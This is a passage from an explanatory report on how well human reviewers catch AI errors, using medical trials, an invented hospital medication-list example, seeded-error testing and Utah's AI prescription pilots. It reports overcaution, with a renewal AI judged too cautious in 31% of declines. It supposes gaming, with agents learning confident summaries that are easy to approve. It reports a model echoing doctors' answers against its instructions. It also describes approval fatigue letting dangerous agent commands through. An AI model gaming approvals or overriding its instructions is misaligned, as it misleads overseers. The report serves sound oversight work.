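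The AI alone averaged 87%, and the researchers had not planted any errors. With an AI that good, almost anything that brings doctors closer to its answers will raise their scores. The trial supports showing the AI first for passing on good advice, but it provides little evidence about catching bad advice. Answering first did not fully protect doctors from being misled. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

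The trial also showed that an AI asked for a second opinion may repeat the doctor's own answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In a matching sample where the AI had not seen any doctor's answers, the figure was only 3%. Doctors may therefore mistake a repetition of their own opinion for independent confirmation.

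A hospital can avoid this by having the model draft each medication list from the patient's record alone and hiding the draft until the pharmacist has recorded a view. Having the pharmacist write a whole list would remove most of the saving from using AI, so they could instead answer a few questions about the most harmful errors, such as whether this patient needs a blood thinner and which old drugs should be stopped. This would focus the extra effort on omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice in a finished draft. Nobody has yet shown that this shorter version works.

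### What the reviewer sees

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues have run two randomised trials on how doctors handle wrong advice from a language model. The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

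About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the flawed set did no harm in the three cases where its recommendations were sound, the loss in the other three was about twice the average.

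The comparison group had good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of help from right ones. The trial also doesn't show whether the source of the advice mattered. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have misled the doctors just as much. To show that doctors defer to machines in particular, a trial would have to present the same wrong advice under a human name.

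Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran that comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers. They showed each teacher a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10, which they attributed either to a colleague or to an AI. The score was always wrong, because the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair score by counting. The teachers then gave their own score.

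A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair score. When the score was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair score if it came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, but they measured those opinions only after the grading.

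Most of the gap appeared regardless of who was named as the source of the score, as one would expect if any wrong starting point misleads people. But the AI label increased the harm when the score was too low. The effect may differ in size for doctors making a diagnosis, where the stakes are higher than for teachers giving one mark on a survey. For an organisation choosing a remedy, the result is mainly evidence against relying on training about the quirks of AI. If any wrong answer can mislead reviewers, they need evidence or warnings about the specific case they are reviewing.

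Qazi's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning of this kind. In the trial, 72 doctors received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also got two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light and based on the average judgement of three other language models.

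Doctors who got the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or substantial. Because the same doctors received both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since a doctor can't use an overall accuracy figure to decide which recommendation to doubt. In the heart-sound experiment, the reported accuracy of 96% may even have led people to trust a failing AI for longer. But a green light beside a wrong recommendation could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked, so the cue's usefulness depends on how reliable the models behind it are.

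Dratsch has suggested similar measures, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). An AI could show the probability of each output, and hospitals could teach users how the system reasons. A probability helps only if it is lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. If the hospital's model reported 97% confidence for good and bad medication lists alike, the pharmacist would have another reason to sign even the bad ones.

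How people receive the AI's analysis may also matter. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than doctors without it, who scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and found a clear gain. They credit their design, which gave every doctor a structured analysis and a comparison of the doctor's view with the AI's. Some doctors in the earlier trial may never have got a good answer from the chatbot. But the two trials recruited different people a year apart, and 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

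All these trials used written cases or recordings, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier was barely better than chance at telling the notes apart, which suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The trial included no planted errors, though, so it can't show how doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

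### How much time the reviewer gets

A reviewer with 29 seconds for a medication list can't check it properly, but more time doesn't guarantee a proper check. The doctors in the first Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case and could use other medical resources, but wrong recommendations still misled them. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked. None of these studies compared groups given different amounts of time, so they can't show how much time is enough.

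Cognitive forcing appears to make reviews take longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's output first took an average of 631 seconds per case, while those who answered first took 688. Six people in the second group had not followed the instructions. Excluding them raised that group's average to 723 seconds, 92 seconds more than the other group's.

Suppose a pharmacist at the invented hospital also needed 92 extra seconds to record a view before seeing each list. For 1,000 lists a day, that adds nearly 26 hours of work and costs about $1,530 at $60 an hour. If catching a harmful list prevents $2,000 of harm, the extra time pays for itself once the pharmacists catch one more of the day's 20 harmful lists. The hospital could spend less by asking for a recorded view only when a patient takes a high-risk drug.

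AI output takes time to read. In the eye-tracking study, readers took 34 seconds to interpret mammograms with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. A manager who shortens the time per case because the AI has already checked it may therefore be giving readers less time when they have more to review.

Even when reviewers have plenty of time for each case, a long shift can undo the benefit. Bainbridge observed that people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching for rare events. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose compulsory breaks, shifts shared among several people, and rotation between work with and without AI. Rotation would also give pharmacists practice at writing lists themselves. Locking the approval button for a minute is cheaper than these measures, but the pharmacist can spend that minute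 on something else.

### Correct answers that reviewers change

Most of the measures so far are meant to make people more willing to disagree with an AI, which is harmful when the AI is right. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right about 90% of the recordings, so participants could have scored 90% by accepting every suggestion. They scored 81%, which means they rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct suggestions, depending on how many of its wrong ones they caught.

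When the AI became less reliable, the participants did better than it did. Their review lowered accuracy by about 9 points while the AI was good and raised it by 58 when the AI was always wrong. If those were the only two possible states and every error did equal harm, review would raise average accuracy only if the AI was broken more than about an eighth of the time. A hospital that watches results across many patients should notice such a large collapse well before it had lasted an eighth of the time. Schlicker and colleagues make the related point that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction.

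An essay in the medical journal *JAMA* goes further. According to Medical Economics, it argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. This claim is about average accuracy, and a hospital might accept a slightly lower average if its pharmacists reliably stopped the few errors that could kill someone. The hospital would need evidence that they do, because experiments so far give little reason to assume it.

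A reviewer should therefore need a reason to change an answer as well as a reason to accept one. Encouraging reviewers to be sceptical in general makes them reject more outputs without helping them choose which ones to reject. A traffic light tied to the individual case might at least help them doubt the right outputs.

### What accepting or rejecting requires

On many screens, accepting a draft takes one click, while rejecting it may require a typed explanation and a call to the ward, and make the patient wait. People avoid checks that take effort, as the maze studies found, so this arrangement favours acceptance whatever the policy is. Targets for cases cleared per hour have the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and separating reviewing from any job that benefits from approval.

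Removing the accept button is one response, but it may not be enough, because people can enter a score without working it out themselves. The Greek teachers had no such button and had to enter their own score, yet many stayed close to the wrong one.

A more promising requirement is for the reviewer to name the evidence. To approve or change a reduced dose, the pharmacist would enter the latest kidney result from the laboratory system. Both choices would then take about the same effort, and the pharmacist would have to check information outside the draft. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers a question at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change their mind. If that question appeared on every list, people would probably soon paste in a standard reply, so the hospital should reserve such questions for decisions where a thoughtful answer could prevent serious harm.

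When a pharmacist's recorded first view conflicts with the AI's draft on something important, the system can send the case to a second pharmacist before anyone settles on an answer. In the heart-sound experiment, people resolved such conflicts alone and sometimes gave up a correct answer. A second pharmacist who sees both views without knowing which came from the AI would have less reason to defer to either. Sending only these cases would take far less staff time than having two people read every list, but it would miss any error that the first pharmacist and the AI both made.

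Dratsch also recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions. This may make reviewers more careful if they have the time and evidence they need. Otherwise, it gives them a reason to protect themselves, perhaps by rejecting anything doubtful and causing delays later. None of the trials described here tested accountability, or different consequences for accepting and rejecting, so the case for these measures rests mostly on reasoning.

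### Repeated approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user's permission before taking an action. A coding agent may ask dozens of times in a session, and its user can develop approval fatigue, where they stop paying attention to what they approve.

Several things lead people to approve an agent's requests without reading them. Nearly every request is harmless, so this usually has no bad result. The person overseeing the agent is usually also the person using it, who wants the task finished and is interrupted by each request. To judge a single command properly, they would need to know what the agent has done so far and what it plans to do next. Mitchell and colleagues argue that existing interfaces do little to help people keep track of this.

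Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test. The company, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced one ordinary permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

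Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session about five testers in six approved the command. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with a real system. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that human approval works badly, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the 5% catch rate would have to rise a lot before such approvals became a dependable safeguard.

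In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because every approval might have been correct. But many users seem to want to be rid of the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched them off or told the system to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If an organisation asks for approval too often, people can end up switching off the approval step altogether.

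Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions. People evidently engage more with plans, though many of those rejections may reflect a change of mind about the task rather than a concern about danger. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said.

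They describe three ways to combine the two levels. The organisation can define in advance what the agent may do without approval. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they fit. It can also stop for explicit approval before a consequential step. If the hospital's model asked a pharmacist to approve each of ten drugs on every list, it would generate 10,000 requests a day. It could instead present each list whole and request separate approval only before stopping a blood thinner or sending an order to the ward. Batching suits work that the hospital can still undo, but a request for approval comes too late once the order has gone out.

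Careless approvals can also affect later versions of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains the agent on it, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. They have not measured whether this happens. An organisation that shares approval data with its supplier can reduce the risk by marking which decisions were later audited.

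### Choosing an arrangement

Warnings tied to individual cases have the clearest support of the measures researchers have tested against planted errors. The evidence comes from one trial with 72 doctors, which combined the warnings with a general accuracy figure. For AI agents, there is good evidence that frequent small approvals fail, and weaker evidence that larger, rarer ones work. Longer review times, breaks and a requirement to cite evidence are sensible precautions, but nobody has yet measured their benefits in these settings.

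Whether the person or the AI should go first is unsettled, and the answer may depend on the job. Showing the AI's answer first makes more sense when the AI is usually better than the reviewer and the organisation has another way to notice if it gets worse. If the reviewer can form a view quickly and a missed error could do severe harm, it makes more sense for them to record that view before seeing the AI's. That order needs a rule for handling disagreements, since reviewers may otherwise abandon a view that was right.

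The hospital could run its own comparison by randomly assigning half of its medication lists to each order. If pharmacists caught 75% of harmful lists with one order and 85% with the other, the hospital would need about 250 harmful lists in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 harmful lists a day across both halves, that would take 25 days. Somebody would also need a separate way to find the harmful lists that the pharmacists missed.

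## Measuring what reviewers catch and deciding how much to check

After an organisation chooses how its reviewers will work, it needs to know how many errors they miss. Most organisations record signatures, review times and overrides (outputs that reviewers changed or rejected). These records can all look good even when reviewers miss most of the errors.

A signature shows only that somebody approved the output. A very short review time is more informative, because nobody can compare a medication list with a patient's record in ten seconds. But a long review time may mean that the pharmacist was on the phone, and wrong advice misled doctors in the Pakistani trial even when they had ample time.

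The override rate is the most tempting figure because it seems to count corrections. In fact it mixes good corrections with bad ones:

override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

As in the earlier cost formula, *p* is the probability of an error and *d* is the detection rate. The new term, *f*, is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the check rejects or changes. Suppose 2% of the hospital's lists are harmful, and the pharmacists catch 60% of those and change 2% of the good ones. The override rate is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 3.2%. Pharmacists who caught no harmful lists and changed about 3.2% of the good ones would have the same override rate. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since the model may have improved or the pharmacists may have stopped checking.

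To calculate a detection rate, the hospital has to know which errors reviewers missed as well as which they caught. It could ask experts to recheck a random sample with more time, but harmful lists are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a set of 1,000 items with 20 defects, the same rate as the hospital's. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so one missed defect would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The hospital's experts would have to reread about 5,000 lists to find 100 harmful ones.

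### How to run a seeded-error test

Testing reviewers takes less work with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs to see whether reviewers notice them. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was a test of this kind.

Airport security has long used the same method. Software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and a message later tells the screener that the weapon wasn't real. Missing it puts nothing dangerous on the plane, because the weapon exists only on the screen. A hospital has to take deliberate steps to keep planted errors from affecting patients, since an error in a real patient's list could cause harm if the pharmacist missed it.

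The hospital could run its test in six steps.

1. Choose the errors. Incident reports are a good start, but they contain only mistakes that somebody noticed. Expert audits can add the ones that reviewers tend to miss, such as omitted drugs.

2. Build the cases. Take old lists that two pharmacists have independently confirmed as correct, change one thing in each, and attach them to fictional patients with complete records. Mistakes that the model really made are better than invented ones, which may be too obvious. A colleague who did not build the cases should then try to pick them out from real lists. If the colleague can do it by spotting an odd name or date, so can the reviewers.

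3. Add correct lists for other fictional patients. Without them, the test can't measure false alarms.

4. Mix the cases into the normal queue, a few at a time. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when.

5. Block their release. The software should refuse to print or send anything for a test patient, even after the pharmacist approves it, because a missed error is the one that would otherwise get out. Tell the pharmacist about the test as soon as they decide, before they phone a ward about someone who doesn't exist. One person should account for every test list at the end of the day.

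6. Score the version that the pharmacist would have released. A seeded error counts as caught only if that version no longer contains it. Changing a different line doesn't count.

Seeding too many errors per day would make the review look better than it is. Adding five to the hospital's 1,000 lists raises the share of harmful lists from 2% to about 2.5%. Adding 50 would raise it to nearly 7%, and pharmacists who met errors that often would probably stay more alert than usual. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

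If the hospital added five lists with seeded errors and 20 correct lists each day, it would have 100 lists with errors and 400 correct lists after 20 days. Reviewing those 500 extra lists at six minutes each would take 50 hours and cost $3,000.

### What the result means for patients

Suppose the pharmacists catch 60 of the 100 seeded errors. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69% (by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions). If they do as well on real errors, they catch 12 of the day's 20 harmful lists and miss 8, with a range of about 6 to 10 missed across the interval. Missing 8 a day comes to roughly 2,900 patients a year.

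Suppose they also change 8 of the 400 correct lists. The false-alarm rate is then 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 4%, so the pharmacists change around 20 correct lists a day. Many of those changes will be harmless, but someone should check whether each one introduced an error.

The earlier cost calculation was based on the pharmacists catching 15 of the 20 harmful lists, or 75%. That rate is above the top of the interval, so the hospital should stop using it. At 60%, the expected benefit of the check falls from $30 to $24 per list, which is still well above its cost of $6.49.

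The interval allows for chance but not for a difference between the seeded errors and the real ones, which may matter more. Suppose the pharmacists caught 45 of the 50 seeded errors that were visible on the list itself, such as a duplicate painkiller, but only 15 of the 50 that were missing drugs. If 14 of the 20 real errors a day are missing drugs, the pharmacists would catch about 10 of the 20 rather than 12. The hospital should therefore report a detection rate for each type of error and weight the rates by how common each type is among real errors.

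The hospital would need around 370 seeded errors to narrow the interval to about 5 points either side of 60%.

### Doing better than the AI, or no worse than a person

Whether 60% is good enough depends on the alternative. If the hospital already uses the model and wants to know whether pharmacist review is worth paying for, the reviewed lists have to be better than the model's unreviewed lists. If the hospital is deciding whether to use the model, the reviewed lists have to be at least as good as the ones pharmacists would write themselves.

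The model alone produces 20 harmful lists per 1,000. Review reduces that to 8, as long as the pharmacists introduce no harmful errors of their own. Suppose pharmacists working without the model would produce 9. The reviewed lists are then slightly better at the central estimate, but if the true detection rate is 50%, 10 harmful lists get through and patients are slightly less safe than they would be without the model. The hospital might accept one extra harmful list per 1,000 in return for the time saved. It should set that margin before seeing the results, so that it isn't tempted to choose one the review happens to meet.

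Each standard can mislead when used alone. A hospital that asked only whether review improves on the AI could adopt a terrible model, because almost any review would improve on it. A hospital that asked only whether its lists are as good as a pharmacist's could keep a harmful review. Suppose the supplier improves the model until only 2 lists in 1,000 are harmful. The hospital's lists would then be far better than the pharmacists', with their 9 in 1,000, whether or not anyone reviewed them. At a 60% detection rate, review would remove 1.2 harmful lists per 1,000, so it adds more harmful lists than it removes if the pharmacists introduce a harmful error into more than about one good list in 830.

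Older experiments show this pattern. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, combining people and AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI. When the AI alone was better, adding a person made results significantly worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. Both reviews cover older systems, so they are better evidence for the pattern than for how a current model compares with a doctor.

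The *JAMA* essay that cites both reviews attributes part of the loss to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI companies, which is a reason to check the claim locally. The hospital can do this by measuring how often its own pharmacists override the correct lists in a seeded-error test.

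The test alone can't show whether review meets either standard, because its cases are artificial. The hospital could take a sample of real lists and ask independent experts to grade the model's draft and the released version of each, without telling them which is which. It could also have pharmacists write a random share of lists from scratch for the same experts to grade.

### Reviewers differ in ability

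A team's 60% detection rate may hide large differences between its members. There is evidence of this from facial recognition, where many organisations have a person review a match before acting on it. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder. The researchers gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgements of facial similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems.

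People varied widely in ability. The highest scorers on the test were much more likely to agree with the algorithms about similarities, and Dobolyi concludes that the systems perform about as well as these stronger recognisers. The average person may therefore be worse than the system they are supposed to correct. Dobolyi says "you need to have a measure of how good a person is at this ...".

The study measured how much people and algorithms agreed about the similarity of faces, not how often reviewers caught a false match. A reviewer who usually agrees with a good system may be an excellent judge of faces but add little if they make the same mistakes as the system. Agreement sometimes differed for Black and white faces, and the differences varied by system, so a reviewer who works well with one system may work less well with its replacement.

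The hospital would need a lot of data to compare individual pharmacists. If 13 pharmacists share 100 seeded errors, each sees about eight. One who catches five of eight has a detection rate of 63%, but the 95% interval runs from 31% to 86%, so ranking pharmacists on that basis would be unfair. If the hospital kept seeding five errors a day for a year, each pharmacist would see about 140. That is enough to identify someone who needs training, or one who should take the hardest cases. If managers used the scores for punishment, the pharmacists would have a reason to look for signs that they were being tested instead of looking for errors.

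### When output outgrows review time

All these detection rates assume that reviewers have enough time. Naito expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the time it takes to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. The hospital's lists take 100 hours a day and 13 pharmacists have 104, so the team just about keeps up.

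Suppose the hospital also starts using the model in its outpatient clinics, and output rises to 1,500 lists a day with the same share of harmful ones. Proper review would take 150 hours a day, or about 19 pharmacists. If the hospital doesn't hire anyone, it can leave some lists unread or read them all faster. The table is based on three assumptions: 30% of lists include a high-risk drug, these lists contain 70% of the harmful errors, and the detection rate falls from 60% to 45% when pharmacists have about four minutes per list.

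| Arrangement | Harmful lists caught per day | Harmful lists released per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lists, all reviewed for six minutes | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,500 lists, 1,040 chosen at random for a six-minute review | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 1,500 lists, all reviewed for about four minutes | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 1,500 lists, high-risk ones first, six minutes each until time runs out | 15.6 | 14.4 |

With random selection, the number of harmful lists that reach patients more than doubles, but the number that pharmacists catch hardly changes. A manager who tracks only corrections would miss the increase. Naito makes the same point in symbols, writing that an institution observes and responds to *V* × *p* × *d* errors, while another *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*) go undetected and rise with volume.

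Reading high-risk lists first is the best of the three ways to handle 1,500 lists, though the hospital would still release far more harmful lists than before. Reading everything faster might do better or worse than the table shows, depending on how far the detection rate falls, and it beats random selection only if the rate stays above about 42%. The best evidence Naito cites on the effects of faster review comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

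Hiring may not solve the problem if output keeps growing. In Naito's model, the reviewing workload grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring adds reviewers at a steady pace at best, so the workload eventually exceeds what the reviewers can handle. At 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed team delays this by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the model an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to places where anyone can submit work, such as courts and patent offices.

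Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, because the hospital controls its caseload and may be able to train or hire enough reviewers. The same is true of discharge lists, since AI doesn't create more patients to send home. But a hospital can keep finding new work for a general-purpose model, such as referral letters and replies to patients, and may expect the same people to check all of it. The simplest protection is to work out how many review hours each new use needs before approving it, and to reject it if reviewers don't have those hours.

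### What a clean sample can prove

Of these arrangements, only reviewing every output gives every patient some protection. If pharmacists read a random sample of 10% of patients' lists, they can catch at most about 10% of the harmful ones, however skilled they are.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate. A sample weighted towards high-risk cases finds more errors for the same effort, but it overstates the error rate unless somebody corrects for the weighting. Suppose 300 of the hospital's 1,000 daily lists contain a high-risk drug. Over several weeks, experts check 150 high-risk lists and find seven harmful ones, then check 150 others and find one. The raw rate is 8 in 300, or 2.7%. Weighting each group by its share of all lists gives 0.3 × 7/150 + 0.7 × 1/150, or about 1.9%.

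A sample with no errors in it is less reassuring than it seems. If a share *p* of all outputs is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen output is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

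*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If experts check 300 random outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. This estimate is known as the rule of three.

Suppose the hospital's experts check 10 released lists a day for 30 days and find nothing harmful. The true rate of harmful lists could still be as high as 1%, which is 10 patients a day. If the rate were 0.8%, the residual error rate from the seeded-error test, the experts would still find nothing harmful in 300 lists about 9% of the time. To show that no more than one list in 1,000 is harmful, they would need to check about 3,000 lists and find nothing harmful.

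The rule also holds only if the experts notice every error in the lists they check. If they catch only 80% of errors, the bound for 300 lists rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If they check only what is on each list, they will miss every omission, so even a large sample with no errors found is not evidence that omissions are rare.

### Relaxing review in stages

An organisation can start by reviewing everything and move to reviewing a sample as evidence accumulates. At a 60% detection rate, the hospital's six-minute check costs more than it saves once fewer than about 5 lists in 1,000 contain harmful errors. If experts found no harmful errors in about 600 randomly chosen low-risk lists, the hospital could use the rule of three to show that the rate for those lists is below that level. The experts would have to judge the model's drafts rather than the corrected lists, because the hospital is considering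 whether to stop making those corrections.

Utah is trying this approach with prescriptions. An AI system from the company Doctronic assesses patients who want to renew a prescription, and the state agreed to suspend some of its rules temporarily so that the company could test it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. Doctors first approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, then review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally check random samples.

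Two other pilots follow a similar plan. The Utah Department of Commerce gives numerical targets for Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot of Nolla Health, whose system issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments.

| Pilot | Doctors review every case before issue | Doctors review cases after issue | Doctors review samples |
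|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Until a medication group reaches 250 prescriptions | Soon after issue | At random |
| Legion | First 250 requests; they must agree with the AI in over 98% | Next 1,000 requests; they must agree in over 99% | At random, monthly |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily | Weekly |

The current Doctronic rule, which appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter than the original. Doctronic could once move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, and the office must still approve the move. This is a clear improvement because 250 faultless renewals spread evenly over ten groups would give each group only 25, leaving an upper bound of about 11% on its error rate. With 250 in one group, the bound is 1.2%. Jarmak likewise recommends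 widening a coding agent's authority one step at a time within each type of action, without counting its success at other types.

The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe anything new, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. A licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of the company's doctors. The published term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and the office can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

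It is less clear how thorough the second phase will be. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but Healthesystems describes an original plan to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. If doctors checked 1,000 cases and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3%. If they checked only 100 of those cases and found none, it would be 3%.

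In May 2026, Doctronic published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

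The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because second doctors saw only the cases where the first had not approved the renewal. Their opinions could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer test would also send them a random share of the renewals the first doctor had approved. The company's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other and that an independent evaluation has begun.

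Even a fair agreement rate doesn't measure how many errors doctors would catch. A doctor who approved every AI decision would agree with the AI 100% of the time and help it pass any threshold. High agreement can also arise by chance when nearly every case passes. In Jarmak's example, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90, but chance alone would produce agreement on 82. The agreement figures would be more informative if Utah also planted unsafe renewals among the cases and reported how many the doctors stopped.

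The doctors judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice something it failed to ask about. In a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical board, the American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It opposes letting an AI approve renewals unless a doctor reviews them at the time.

In April 2026, eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every decision. That argument depends on how many bad renewals the doctors would catch. There was also some direct evidence of safety. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic's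 analysis rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor to moderate risks at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The state does have ways to notice problems later. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on approvals, refusals, agreement rates and complaints, and lets the office end the pilot at any time. In pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla's, if a patient is severely harmed, the AI can no longer issue prescriptions by itself and full review resumes.

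The hospital would need a similar rule, because experts checking a small sample can be slow to find a sudden fault. Suppose it replaced full review of its 700 low-risk lists a day with expert checks of ten a day, chosen at random. If an update then raised the share of harmful lists to 2%, the experts would take five days on average to find the first one, even if they never missed an error. By then, about 70 patients would have gone home with a harmful list. The hospital could shorten the delay by returning to full review for a few days after every update.

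## Adding a second check that fails on different cases

At a 60% detection rate, the hospital's pharmacists miss 8 of the day's 20 harmful medication lists. The hospital could add a second check to catch some of those 8. This is called redundancy, which means that more than one component or check can do the same job, so one can fail safely. A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one missed, and a reviewer who is good at finding errors in general can still be poor at finding those.

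### How many errors remain after two checks

The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong after all checks. With two checks, it is

residual error rate = *p* × (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>)

where *p* is the share of outputs that were wrong to begin with and *d*<sub>1</sub> is the first check's detection rate. The last term, *d*<sub>2</sub>, is the share of the first check's misses that the second check catches.

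Two checks are independent if the second is just as likely to catch an error that the first missed as one that the first caught. If two independent pharmacists each catch 60% of errors, the residual error rate is 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0032, so 3.2 harmful lists a day reach patients. If the second pharmacist catches only 30% of what the first missed, the rate is 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.0056, or 5.6 lists a day. (Any errors that the pharmacists introduce come on top.)

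To measure *d*<sub>2</sub>, the hospital has to give both pharmacists the same seeded errors, without letting them see each other's answers, and count the errors that both missed. The second pharmacist's overall detection rate isn't enough to determine *d*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose a test with 100 seeded errors gives this result.

| | Second pharmacist caught it | Second pharmacist missed it |
|---|---|---|
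| First pharmacist caught it | 48 | 12 |
| First pharmacist missed it | 12 | 28 |

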